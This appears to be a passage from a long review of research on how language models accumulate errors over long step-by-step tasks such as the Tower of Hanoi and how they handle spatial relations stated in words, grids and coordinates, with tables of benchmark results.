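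*A model of errors in transformers* tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, with about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted the results poorly. The paper proposes instead that a model pays a little attention to irrelevant tokens at each step, and that these small errors add up over the text until they pass a threshold and produce a wrong token. The resulting curve has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

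1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares the two formulas after setting both to 50% at 100 steps. These are illustrative values, not measurements.

| Steps | Independent errors (%) | Accumulating noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84 | over 99.9 |
| 50 | 71 | 94 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 25 | 16 |
| 400 | 6 | 4 |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays nearly perfect for a while and then drops quickly. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's method hasn't changed. One of the eight tasks was a version of the Tower of Hanoi with randomly labeled disks, so that models couldn't recall a solution, and with a simple rule in the prompt. At move n, the model writes n in binary, and the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right, determines which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the model moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still fell along this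 curve as the number of moves grew.

This is good evidence that the Hanoi collapse comes from accumulated mistakes, but weaker evidence about what causes them. A curve that assumes the small errors don't reinforce one another fits about as well, with a larger q. The paper's practical test is more persuasive. If the mistakes come from attention to the wrong digits, labeling the digits should help. Gemini 2.5 Flash was therefore prompted to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. Flash then beat the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

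The Apple results also contradict the assumption that the risk of error is the same at every move. If Claude's first mistake with eight disks comes at around move 40, its error rate should be roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate it would complete the 31-move five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but it was nearly perfect. Under the formula, the number of disks shouldn't affect how far a model gets, but Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks and lasted for more than 100 moves with ten.

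Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, reaches a bleaker conclusion than any of these studies. Liao measures how strongly a model's internal state favors the correct conclusion over its opposite, and argues that this advantage shrinks by at least a constant factor with every step. If each step kept 99% of the advantage, about a tenth would remain after 229 steps. But Liao assumes the constant shrinkage rather than deriving it, and the theorem leaves out backtracking and outside information that could correct the model. Real models can reread the question and check their work, so the theorem describes the worst way to run a long task better than it describes an unavoidable limit.

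### Splitting the task and voting

Liao advises breaking a long task into short segments, and the experiments support this, with one important exception. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme form of this approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning phase.

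Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. MAKER then did two things to catch errors:

1. It threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because rambling answers were much more often wrong.
2. It asked again until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

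If a step has one likely wrong answer, and the model gives the right answer with probability p, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For k = 3 and an error rate of 0.1%, voting picks the wrong answer about once in a billion steps. A run of a million steps would then succeed about 99.9% of the time, but would essentially never succeed without voting.

The calculation only works if errors are mostly random, so that a second attempt at the same step usually comes out right. This held fairly well. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1 mini got no step wrong both times. But one step in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting.

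Splitting the task worked for MAKER but hardly helped Dellibarda Varela's group, probably because MAKER's prompts spelled out the strategy and its voting caught errors. MAKER is a method for executing a known plan, and Meyerson and colleagues leave finding the plan to other work.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting makes accuracy worse, however, on a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time (p = 0.4 in the voting formula), a lead of three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time.

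Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checker Jumping, even though the prompt included the best strategy. The table shows the per-step error rates from *LEAD* and MAKER.

| Source | Model and task | Error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Meyerson and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, Hanoi, short answers | roughly 0.1% |
| Meyerson and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, Hanoi, answers over about 700 tokens | roughly 10% |
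| Pushkin and Abbé | o4-mini, Hanoi, up to 12 disks | at most 8% on any step |
| Pushkin and Abbé | o4-mini, Checker Jumping, 12 or more per color | near zero on most steps, over 50% on a few |
| Pushkin and Abbé | GPT-5.2, Checker Jumping, 15 per color | near zero on most steps, over 50% on a few |

When each call sees only the current position, the model can't use later moves to detect a wrong one, so one bad step ruins the whole run. Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, lets the model look ahead. It first asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they differ, it asks the model to play out eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It keeps only the sequences that agree with the moves already made, and counts their votes for the current move until one answer leads by three. A wrong move often leads to trouble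 a few moves later, so looking ahead gives the model a chance to notice and revise it.

The success rates for GPT-5.2 on Checker Jumping show how uneven the difficulty is:

| Checkers per color | Moves needed | One move per call, with voting (%) | LEAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 80 |

The number of steps alone can't explain the voting column, where success goes from 100% to 0% and back to 96% as the puzzle gets longer. One or two steps that GPT-5.2 consistently gets wrong would explain this pattern. Different models got stuck on largely different steps, so asking a second model might help as much as looking ahead, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this.

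Looking eight moves ahead takes much more computation than asking for one move, so LEAD does it only when the replies disagree. Looking ahead also made o4-mini slightly less accurate on the easy steps. Even so, o4-mini solved the 13-checker puzzle 76% of the time with LEAD and never with voting alone.

GPT-5.2 seems to be the newest model with published results on these puzzles. In the 2025 Apple tests, models' accuracy was already collapsing at four checkers per color, or 24 moves, so progress since then looks large. But some of it comes from the strategy in the prompt and the method rather than better models.

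### Why a model can write a long proof and still lose count

A model that makes occasional mistakes can still write a long proof if a proof checker catches them. One invalid step would spoil the millions of lines in Anthropic's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but the Lean proof checker rejects such a step, and the model can then try again.

Suppose a model is writing a 1,000-step proof and gets each step wrong 10% of the time. Without a checker, its chance of getting every step right is practically zero. If a checker catches every mistake and the model retries, each step takes 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, attempts on average, so the model can finish the proof in about 1,111 attempts.

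This works only if the model can eventually get past every step, which is also easier in a proof. A mathematician who can't prove one intermediate result can often find a different one that also leads to the theorem. The Tower of Hanoi has essentially one efficient sequence of moves, so a model that keeps choosing the wrong disk can't simply take another route. Checking that each move is legal isn't enough either, since the two copies of Gemini moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule. In a proof, an intermediate result stays proved, so a prover that keeps its results can build on them.

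For a mechanical procedure, it is usually better for the model to write a program. Listing the 32,767 moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about 330,000 tokens, while the programs that Lawsen collected took fewer than 5,000. The model has to get only a few steps right in each program, and the computer then repeats them without error.

Shojaee and colleagues reject letting a model write a program as a test of reasoning. They compare it to letting a student use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. This is a fair defense of their experiment, which was meant to measure execution. But they also doubt that a model that can't follow long sequences of steps could write complex code, and Lawsen's small test suggests otherwise, at least for short programs. A model can understand a procedure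 well enough to program it and still be unable to carry out thousands of its steps in a row.

Anyone who knows how to add could work through the sum of two 1,000-digit numbers on paper, but most people would make a mistake somewhere, as the strongest models in Mohsenvand's test sometimes did.

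## How models combine spatial relations stated in words

In the floor plan with the lamp, the table and the sofa, reversing "the lamp is left of the table" to get "the table is right of the lamp" takes one inference. Placing the lamp relative to the sofa requires combining two relations, using rules that aren't in the text.

### Reversing one relation

Models reverse relations well. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tested 32 models on nine formal systems of relations, which cover compass directions, regions and periods of time. A reversal question gives the relation of x to y and asks for the relation of y to x. A composition question gives the relations of x to y and of y to z, and asks for every relation x could have to z.

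With compass directions, 30 of 33 model set-ups reversed every relation correctly (GPT-5.2 counts twice because it ran at two settings). Only GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every compass question right. GPT-4o and three weaker models failed even to combine "x is north of y" with "y is north of z".

Cohn and Blackwell suspect that opposite compass directions often appear in training text, which would fit another of their results. Two of the nine systems contain roughly the same eight relations between regions. When the prompt described these relations in words, 25 set-ups reversed every one correctly, but only nine did when it described them as matrices.

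Models seem to need written steps to combine relations. GPT-5.1 wrote an average of 24 tokens per question, scored 22% on the whole benchmark, and named only 30% of the correct relations in the composition questions. GPT-5 wrote 4,149 tokens on average and scored 90%. These are different models, so the steps may not explain the whole gap. More than two thirds of the composition questions come from systems with 22 or 25 relations, far more than people use in ordinary speech.

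### The speaker's left or the object's left

Reversing a spatial relation is safe only when the frame of reference, the viewpoint that gives words like "left" their meaning, stays the same. Suppose Ben faces north and Ana sits on his left, to the west. Reversing the relation puts Ben on Ana's right, but if Ana turns to face Ben, he is in front of her.

When English speakers say "left", they usually mean the viewer's left. In *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022), 84% of 616 true left/right statements about photographs used the viewer's frame, 11% used the object's own, and 5% were true in both. Speakers of Aboriginal English, however, tend to prefer the object's frame.

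*FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) tests whether models can switch between frames of reference. It gives them descriptions such as "A cat is to the right of a dog from the dog's perspective", along with which way the dog is facing, and asks where the cat is from the dog's perspective or from the camera's. If the dog faces the camera, the cat is on the camera's left. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy when one object was outside the other. Random guessing among left, right, front and back would be correct 25% of the time.

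| Frame in the description | Frame in the question | Direct answer (%) | Written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Camera | 79.7 | 81.7 |
| Object | Object | 88.5 | 91.1 |
| Object | Camera | 45.1 | 76.1 |
| Camera | Object | 46.9 | 53.0 |

When the frames match, the model can copy the answer from the description. When they differ, it has to use the dog's orientation to convert one frame into the other, so even a one-sentence question needs an extra step. Qwen2-72B seemed mostly to copy, since its direct answers were right 94.5% of the time when the description and the question both used the camera's frame, but only 28.7% when the question switched to the object's. Writing out the steps helped a lot when converting in one direction and little in the other.

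These models are from 2024, and newer ones may switch frames more reliably. The problem doesn't arise in the sentences about the lamp, the table and the sofa, because they describe a plan with fixed axes. But someone sitting on the sofa and facing the bottom of the plan would have the lamp on their right, even though it is left of the sofa on the plan.

### Joining two relations

In question (b), the lamp is left of and below the table, and the table is left of and above the sofa. Both horizontal relations are "left of", so they can be chained to show that the lamp is left of the sofa.

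The vertical relations don't chain, because the table is higher than both the lamp and the sofa and the sentences don't give the distances. If the lamp and the table stay where they are, the sofa could be at (9,1), (9,2) or (9,5) without making any sentence false. The lamp would be above the sofa (northwest) in the first case, level with it (west) in the second and below it (southwest) in the third.

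The lamp and the sofa are at the same height in the plan, since both have a y of 2. The sentences leave out that information and all the distances, so neither can be worked out from the words. The right answer to (b) is that the lamp is left of the sofa and that its height relative to the sofa is unknown. This answer would be marked wrong on a test whose answers were taken from the coordinates.

### StepGame

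StepGame, the best-known test of combining directions, avoids this problem by assuming that every relation is one step on a grid, so "left" means exactly one square to the left, in the same row. Shi, Zhang and Lipani introduced it in 2022. Each question gives a short story that places letters relative to one another, then asks how two of them are related. There are nine possible answers (eight directions and "overlap"), and questions take one to ten hops.

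Early results on StepGame are unreliable. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) found in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* that 14 of StepGame's 214 sentence templates didn't match the relation they were meant to express. Some swapped the two objects. Faulty sentences appeared in about 8% of the one-hop questions and 54% of the ten-hop ones, so models would have seemed to get worse as the number of hops grew even if their reasoning had been perfect.

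Li and colleagues corrected the data and compared three ways of prompting GPT-4. In the simplest, the prompt gave five solved examples and GPT-4 wrote only the answer. In another, GPT-4 followed a fixed routine for each link in the chain. It found a sentence that mentioned the current object, restated the relation simply, and added the matching offset to the object's coordinates. For the lamp and the sofa, the routine would go like this:

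1. Put the lamp at (0,0). The lamp is left of and below the table, so the table is to the upper right of the lamp. The offset is (1,1), and the table is at (1,1).
2. The table is left of and above the sofa, so the sofa is to the lower right of the table. The offset is (1,−1), and the sofa is at (2,0).
3. The sofa is to the right of the lamp and level with it, so the lamp is left of the sofa.

This matches the floor plan only because the lamp and the sofa both happen to be four units below the table. If the sofa were at (9,5), the same sentences would lead to the same answer, which would be wrong.

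The last method had GPT-4 find the chain of objects before calculating anything. At each step it proposed possible next objects, judged whether each could lead to the target, and kept the three most promising chains. The table shows the accuracy of all three methods.

| Hops | Answer only (%) | Coordinate routine (%) | Chain first, then routine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 70 | 80 | – |
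| 3 | 55 | 75 | 85 |
| 4 | 45 | 95 | 85 |
| 5 | 40 | 85 | 90 |
| 6 | 25 | 85 | 90 |
| 7 | 40 | 90 | 85 |
| 8 | 35 | 80 | 90 |
| 9 | 35 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 | 25 | 65 | 95 |

GPT-4 answered only 20 questions at each length, so one question is worth five points and small rises and falls mean little. The overall decline is still clear, as GPT-4 without written steps got every one-hop question right but only a quarter of the ten-hop ones. The routine recovered most of that loss, but it also turns the story into coordinates, so much of the improvement on this verbal test may come from replacing words with very easy sums.

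Models can still fail after the chain has been found. When GPT-4 found the chain and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did the remaining steps, accuracy stayed between 15% and 45%.

### Reading the sentences and doing the logic

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-3 (the Davinci version) as a translator only. It turned each sentence into a formal relation, and a logic program did the reasoning by adding up the offsets. Together they made only two mistakes in 1,000 questions spread over all ten lengths. In at least one, GPT-3 took a position between 2 and 3 on a clock face to mean "right" instead of "upper right". When the same model answered directly, it got 77% of the one-hop questions right and 22% of the ten-hop ones.

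GPT-3 could therefore read nearly every sentence but could not combine them. This is good evidence that composition was the hard part, but weaker evidence about reading in general, because StepGame's sentences come from a fixed list of templates, which a lookup table with no language model handled without mistakes.

In *DecompSR*, McPheat, Kaur and Blackwell (2025) built a similar test whose answer key is guaranteed correct, and found that models coped better with changes of wording than with longer chains. The chains run to 100 steps, and according to Cohn and Blackwell, accuracy fell with length even when a solver did the reasoning. Translation errors add up over a long chain just as calculation errors do, and one bad translation can make the answer wrong.

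Most of these StepGame scores are out of date, since GPT-3 and the original GPT-4 are several generations old, but the pattern has persisted. In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026), accuracy when reasoning from the text alone still fell sharply on the longer StepGame chains, although GPT-5.1 did well.

### The same sentences under different rules

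StepGame's assumption about distances is one of several that a test can make. *SpaRC and SpaRP* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) compares StepGame with SpaRTUN, another test that uses spatial stories. Suppose A is left of B, and B is above C. Under StepGame's rules, A is above and to the left of C, but SpaRTUN's rules don't determine the direction from A to C.

Both answers are valid, because the tests differ on three points:

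- StepGame treats objects as points, while SpaRTUN gives them a size.
- In StepGame, "left" means directly left. In SpaRTUN, an object to the left may also be higher or lower.
- StepGame fixes the distances, and SpaRTUN leaves them unknown, so opposite relations can't cancel.

Rizvi and colleagues call this framework SpaRC. They used it to create two new sets of problems with other combinations of assumptions, then added worked solutions to all four sets. The resulting dataset is called SpaRP. Each prompt explained the relevant assumptions and included five worked examples. The table shows how often GPT-4 was exactly right on 1,000 problems from each set, with a single attempt and with a majority vote over 20 attempts.

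| Objects | Meaning of "left" | Distances | One attempt (%) | Vote of 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a size (SpaRTUN) | May also be higher or lower | Unknown | 46.8 | 54.3 |
| Points (StepGame) | Directly left | Fixed | 23.9 | 28.6 |
| Points | Directly left | Unknown | 23.8 | 32.5 |
| With a size | Directly left | Unknown | 21.7 | 32.9 |

StepGame has longer chains than SpaRTUN, so the high score on SpaRTUN doesn't show that its rules are easier to follow. The three sets with the same kind of story are easier to compare. GPT-4's exact scores on them were about equal, but its partial-credit score fell from 41 with fixed distances to 35 and 33 with unknown distances.

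These StepGame scores are far lower than those from the coordinate routine, although GPT-4 wrote out its steps in both studies. The prompts probably matter, since the SpaRP examples joined relations in words without tracking coordinates.

Rizvi and colleagues read 80 of the solutions written by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Common mistakes included giving the relation backwards, copying an earlier relation instead of joining it to the next one, and joining two relations that had no object in common. So models can get a reversal wrong at the end of a long solution, even though they are good at reversal when it is the whole question.

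### Keeping several possibilities open

When the words leave a relation open, the solver sometimes needs more evidence to settle it. Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, tested this with two systems of relations that Cohn and Blackwell also used. One, RCC-8, has eight relations between regions, such as "touches", "partly overlaps" and "is inside". The other has 13 relations between periods of time, such as "before" and "during".

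Suppose a park borders a school, and the school partly overlaps a flood zone. That leaves five possibilities: the park could be separate from the flood zone, touch it, partly overlap it, or lie inside it, with or without touching its edge. Now suppose the park also surrounds a pond, and the pond partly overlaps the flood zone. Then the park must either partly overlap the flood zone or contain it. Only partial overlap is on both lists, so the park partly overlaps the flood zone.

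Neither chain of facts is enough by itself. A solver that picks the most likely relation after the first chain may pick the wrong one. It has to keep all five possibilities, list the possibilities from the other chain, and keep only the relations that appear in both lists. Ordinary written steps work better for a single chain, where each result leads to the next, than for combining two chains this way.

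Khalid and colleagues varied the length of the paths between two regions or periods and the number of paths that the solver had to combine. The prompt listed all the composition rules, with numbers standing for the relations, so models had to apply the rules but did not need to remember them. Models without a reasoning phase did little better than guessing on all but the simplest problems. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

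| Paths | Steps per path | Regions (%) | Times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90 | 78 |
| 2 | 5 | 68 | 56 |
| 2 | 9 | 48 | 44 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 | 34 |
| 3 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 8 | 44 | 36 |

Guessing would give about 13% for regions and 8% for times, and each score comes from 50 problems. If o3-mini had handled two nine-step region paths as reliably as one, it would have got both right about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). It scored 48%, so the extra steps alone don't seem to explain the drop. Part of the difference may be that a single path with one definite answer probably leaves fewer possibilities open along the way.

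The researchers could read the written steps of two smaller reasoning models. Both explored a smaller share of the paths as the number of paths grew. One also wrote less when there were more paths, much as the models in Apple's puzzle tests wrote less near the point where their accuracy collapsed.

Extra training taught ordinary models a shortcut. If every link in a path but one is "equals", the remaining relation is the answer. On region problems with two nine-step paths, a trained version of Qwen2.5-14B recognized every case where the two regions were equal, but none where the first lay strictly inside the second.

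o3-mini came out in January 2025, and newer models are much better at listing possibilities for a single pair of relations. In Cohn and Blackwell's composition questions, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting left out under 2% of the relations it should have named. Most other models more often left out a possible relation than added an impossible one, which suggests that they settle on an answer too early. But these questions involve only one path, so they don't show whether GPT-5.2 can combine several.

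### Words against coordinates

It is therefore doubtful that words are always the easier form for a model. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (March 2026), An, Yang and colleagues compared the two forms more directly. They tested small Qwen and Llama models on four-option multiple-choice questions and allowed only one token for the answer, so the models could not write out intermediate steps.

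The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks, with 200 questions per task and language. In the first, the model had to work out how two objects were related from relations such as "B is left of A". In the second, it had to give the final coordinates after a list of moves, reflections and rotations starting from (0,0,0). In the third, it was given a starting direction and a list of turns.

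| Language | Relations in words (%) | Updating coordinates (%) | Tracking turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.0 | 62.0 | 28.0 |
| Chinese | 47.5 | 52.5 | 28.0 |
| Arabic | 31.0 | 57.5 | 26.0 |

The version of Qwen without instruction training also did better with coordinates than with relations in all three languages. The Llama model scored 4% or less on every task. Guessing would give 25%, so it probably didn't start its answers with a valid letter, and its scores don't measure spatial reasoning.

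Accuracy with coordinates declined fairly steadily as the number of steps grew, while accuracy with relations went up and down. An and colleagues take the steady decline as a sign that models learn coordinate updating more readily. The higher scores with coordinates are better evidence for this, because a steady decline can still be steep. The erratic scores with relations may mean that Qwen resorted to rough guesses for the longer chains.

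Coordinates worked better even though they require arithmetic. An and colleagues found that many of the wrong coordinate answers were purely arithmetic mistakes, but the moves use small numbers, and each one gives a definite new position.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the relation task, however, because the task assumes that all distances are equal, as StepGame does, but the prompt doesn't say so. In the sample question, B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C, and E is right of D. The expected answer is that E is directly behind A, which holds only if the steps left and right are the same length. Without that assumption, E could also be behind and to the left, or behind and to the right. Both are among the options, so a model that reasoned correctly would have no way to choose.

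The answer options in the coordinate questions may also give away the correct one. In the sample, the correct answer is (2,3,1), and each other option differs from it only in the sign of one number, so a model could find the answer by picking the option that most resembles the others.

In the models' middle layers, An and colleagues could partly read off relative positions and coordinates, but they found almost no trace of the direction in the turning task, which fits Qwen's near-chance scores there. The tasks shared only 12% to 18% of their spatial features, so a model that can track a position through a list of moves doesn't necessarily use the same internal mechanisms to relate a lamp to a sofa.

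## Choosing how to put a spatial question to a model

Describing a scene in words and leaving out the numbers doesn't necessarily help a model, even if it handles language better than arithmetic. The small Qwen model, for example, updated coordinates more reliably than it joined verbal relations. How to write down where things are, whether in prose, as a drawn grid or as a list of coordinates, is a separate choice from how much calculation to leave to the model. Models read coordinates well, often better than prose, and go wrong mostly when they have to calculate with them.

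### One grid, six descriptions

Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, compared the formats directly. An agent and a goal stood on a 5-by-5 grid, and a model had to move the agent up, down, left or right, one move per reply, until it reached the goal or ran out of moves. The models saw the same information in six forms:

- Two gave the coordinates of the agent and the goal, either as JSON (a common data format made of labeled fields) or in chess notation, which names a square by a letter and a number.
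- Two drew the grid in text, one with symbols and one with words.
- Two described the grid in prose, one by rows and one by columns.

Six Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, made 100 attempts with each form. The prompt asked for only a single move, so the models answered directly. Coordinates in JSON worked best. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of attempts with JSON, compared with 30% for the best of the drawn and prose forms. The largest model reached it in 98% of attempts with JSON. The two smallest models did about as well as random moves with every form except JSON, reaching the goal roughly 10% of the time.

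The format mattered most for the mid-sized models. The 70- and 90-billion-parameter models scored above 74% with every format, so a strong model can handle an awkward description of a small scene.

Coordinates suit this task because it needs almost no arithmetic. If the agent is at x = 1 and the goal is at x = 4, the model only has to recognize that 4 is larger than 1 and answer "right". With a drawn grid, it first has to work out which column each symbol is in. The result is good evidence that models can read coordinates, but little evidence about whether they can square and add them.

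Martorell also trained simple classifiers to read the layout of the grid from the 8-billion-parameter model's internal states. They worked best around layer 5 for coordinates and prose, and around layer 10 for drawn grids. The model may use its early layers to work out positions from the drawing, which would leave fewer layers for choosing a move. A classifier trained on one form mostly failed on the others, so the model doesn't seem to convert every description into one common map.

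### What a list of coordinates leaves out

Even when a question gives coordinates, it can be unclear whose left and right it means. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, tested models on text-only grids with two meanings of direction words. Suppose a walker at (0,0) faces up the grid and follows the instruction "right 2, forward 1". If directions are fixed to the grid, the walker ends at (2,1). If directions turn with the walker, the walker turns right, moves to (2,0) and continues in the same direction to (3,0).

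In one task, models received a path as a list of coordinates and had to write the instructions for it. The table shows how often they got every step right on 100 paths.

| Model | Directions fixed to the grid (%) | Directions that turn with the walker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 |
| FlanT5-large, trained on the task | 99 | 95 |

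The prompts included a worked example with its reasoning, so the models could work through the steps before answering. The larger ones often found the walker's new heading but didn't use it at the next step. FlanT5-large, which has under a billion parameters, nearly matched Gemini after training on 3,000 examples, so training a small model is a realistic option for someone who asks one kind of question many times.

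The overall shape of an arrangement is also hard to recognize from a list of coordinates. When Sidhu and Hockenmaier listed the positions of blocks and asked what they formed, GPT-4o's shape words matched the correct ones 53% on average, and Gemini's 87%. GPT-4o scored higher on the blocks' colors, at 89%, because the prompt states them directly.

Models also struggle to find routes. *MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) had models navigate mazes knowing only their own coordinates, the goal's coordinates, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction and a record of the cells they had visited. OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15 by 15, and one 30 by 30 maze. Six of the other seven models solved smaller mazes but mostly failed beyond 9 by 9, and GPT-4o-mini solved none. Every failure came from a model returning to the same cell ten times, despite having this record.

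Einarsson also gave the models the same maze coordinates with the instructions in Icelandic. The largest maze Claude Sonnet 4 solved went from 12 by 12 to 8 by 8, and seven of the eight models solved nothing larger than 8 by 8. So the wording around the numbers still affects how well a model uses them.

### Maps and scenes as structured text

*Structured Maps for Landmark-Based Route Instructions with LLMs* (Matsumoto, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2026) compares small street maps written as text with the same maps rendered as images. The text maps were in SVG, a format that describes a drawing in text, and included the coordinates of each road and the name and position of each landmark. A model had to choose the landmark that a person had used when giving directions, either at a turn or near a destination.

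| Model | Turn, image (%) | Turn, text (%) | Destination, image (%) | Destination, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 34 | 40 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 | 27 | 26 | 39 |
| Llama 4 | 21 | 25 | 24 | 28 |

Text did at least as well as the image every time, but each score comes from only 100 questions, so only the gaps of 13 to 15 points mean much. Some of the advantage may also come from having the landmarks' names in the text, while the image models had to read them from small labels. The scores are low partly because a model could choose a sensible landmark that the person hadn't.

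Matsumoto and colleagues replaced longitudes and latitudes with a scale from 0 to 100, which put the turn or destination at (50,50). This is easy to copy and avoids numbers that differ only in their last few digits. But in SVG, y grows downward, so a landmark at (51,32) is above the center. In Einarsson's mazes y also grows downward, but in the floor plan with the lamp and the table it grows upward, so applying the SVG rule there would put the lamp above the table instead of below it. Any prompt with coordinates should state which way both axes run.

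*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has the largest comparison of prose with structured text. It describes simulated homes in eight languages and in a structured form. One set of questions was about what had changed after actions such as moving an object. The table shows five of the twelve models that Pan and colleagues tested on the structured form.

| Model | English (%) | Average of eight languages (%) | Structured text (%) |
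|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 40.1 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.9 | 43.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.2 | 40.6 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.9 | 37.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2 | 19.5 | 49.3 |

Ten of the twelve models scored higher with structured text than with English, and for all twelve, structured text scored 17 to 31 points above the eight-language average. Structured text is therefore especially useful to someone who would otherwise describe a scene in Arabic or Thai, where models did worst.

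It didn't help with questions about how the scene looks from another viewpoint. Compared with English, five models improved, six got worse and one stayed the same. Most scores on these questions were below 35% in either form. Native speakers who tried a sample of them without taking notes got none right in any language, although skipped questions counted as wrong and some languages had only three participants. Like the models, people seem to need to write down the intermediate positions.

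Asking a model to reason can make it fail to produce valid structured output. Pan and colleagues had models describe a scene as JSON, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction made valid JSON less likely for ten of the eleven models in their detailed results. Mistral 7B had the largest drop, from 70.4% valid to 7.3%. They think the reasoning used up the space allowed for the answer, which would make this a failure of formatting, not of spatial reasoning. A sensible workaround is to let the model reason first and ask for the JSON in a separate request, though they didn't test this.

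The effect on accuracy also varied. On the English viewpoint questions, step-by-step prompting raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by 32 points and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16.

A model can also write the structured description itself. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) had models watch a video of a room and list the objects with estimated coordinates, along with the camera's path, before answering questions about it.

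| Model | Direct answer (%) | Ordinary written steps (%) | Map first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.6 | 53.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 36.3 | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 39.8 | 37.5 | 41.4 |

Using a map improves on a direct answer by only two to eight points, but it is more dependable than ordinary written steps, which made two of the three models worse. The details of the map may not matter much, since a simpler kind of map brought Gemini to 59.7%.

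### Doing the geometry first

The strongest case for keeping calculation away from the model comes from real map data. In *Can Large Language Models Integrate Spatial Data?*, Han, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of lines from maps of Bellevue, Washington. One task was to decide whether a sidewalk runs alongside a road, as a pedestrian would see it. The other was to decide whether two lines from different sources show the same sidewalk. Each line was a list of longitudes and latitudes, and the model could use at most ten tokens to answer.

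Given only coordinates, the models averaged between 54% and 60%, which is poor for a yes-or-no question. Han and colleagues then told the models which properties to look at, such as the angle and distance between the lines, but accuracy stayed below 60%. When they calculated those properties with an ordinary program and put the numbers in the prompt, the best scores rose to 98.4% on the first task and 96.0% on the second.

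A smaller test added satellite images to the comparison. These are GPT-4o's scores:

| Input | Sidewalk beside road (%) | Same sidewalk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 58.0 | 81.7 |
| Coordinates and a satellite image | 72.8 | 88.9 |
| Coordinates and precomputed numbers | 94.8 | 95.5 |

Giving the model the numbers saves it the calculation and also shows it which calculation matters. The verbal hints only showed which calculation matters, and they barely helped, so for direct answers the main obstacle seems to be carrying out the calculation rather than planning it.

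The numbers were also nearly enough to answer the questions without a language model. A simple rule with well-chosen cut-offs scored 99.0% and 96.2%. The model added a sense of how close counts as "alongside", which is useful because accuracy with the best single property fell by 33.6 points when the cut-off was badly chosen. But Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were still inaccurate on the sidewalk-and-road task when given the numbers.

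Having models write out their reasoning steps didn't replace giving them precomputed numbers. Han and colleagues read 20 worked solutions from each of several models. The ordinary models named the right properties but then calculated them wrongly, or skipped the calculation and guessed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, calculated precisely but drew bad conclusions. In one case it decided that a sidewalk was too far from a road because their starting points were 23 meters apart, although lines that run side by side can start in different places. Asking a model to review and correct its first answer worked only when the prompt contained the precomputed numbers. With verbal hints alone, reviewing made answers to the sidewalk-and-road task worse on average.

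How much help a model needs depends on the geometry. On short made-up problems, three models averaged 90% at finding the distance from a point to a line segment, 81% at deciding whether a point lies inside a triangle, 70% at deciding whether two segments cross, and 57% at picking out the points that form the outer boundary of a set. Each test had only 50 problems, but the order is what the number of steps in each task would lead one to expect.

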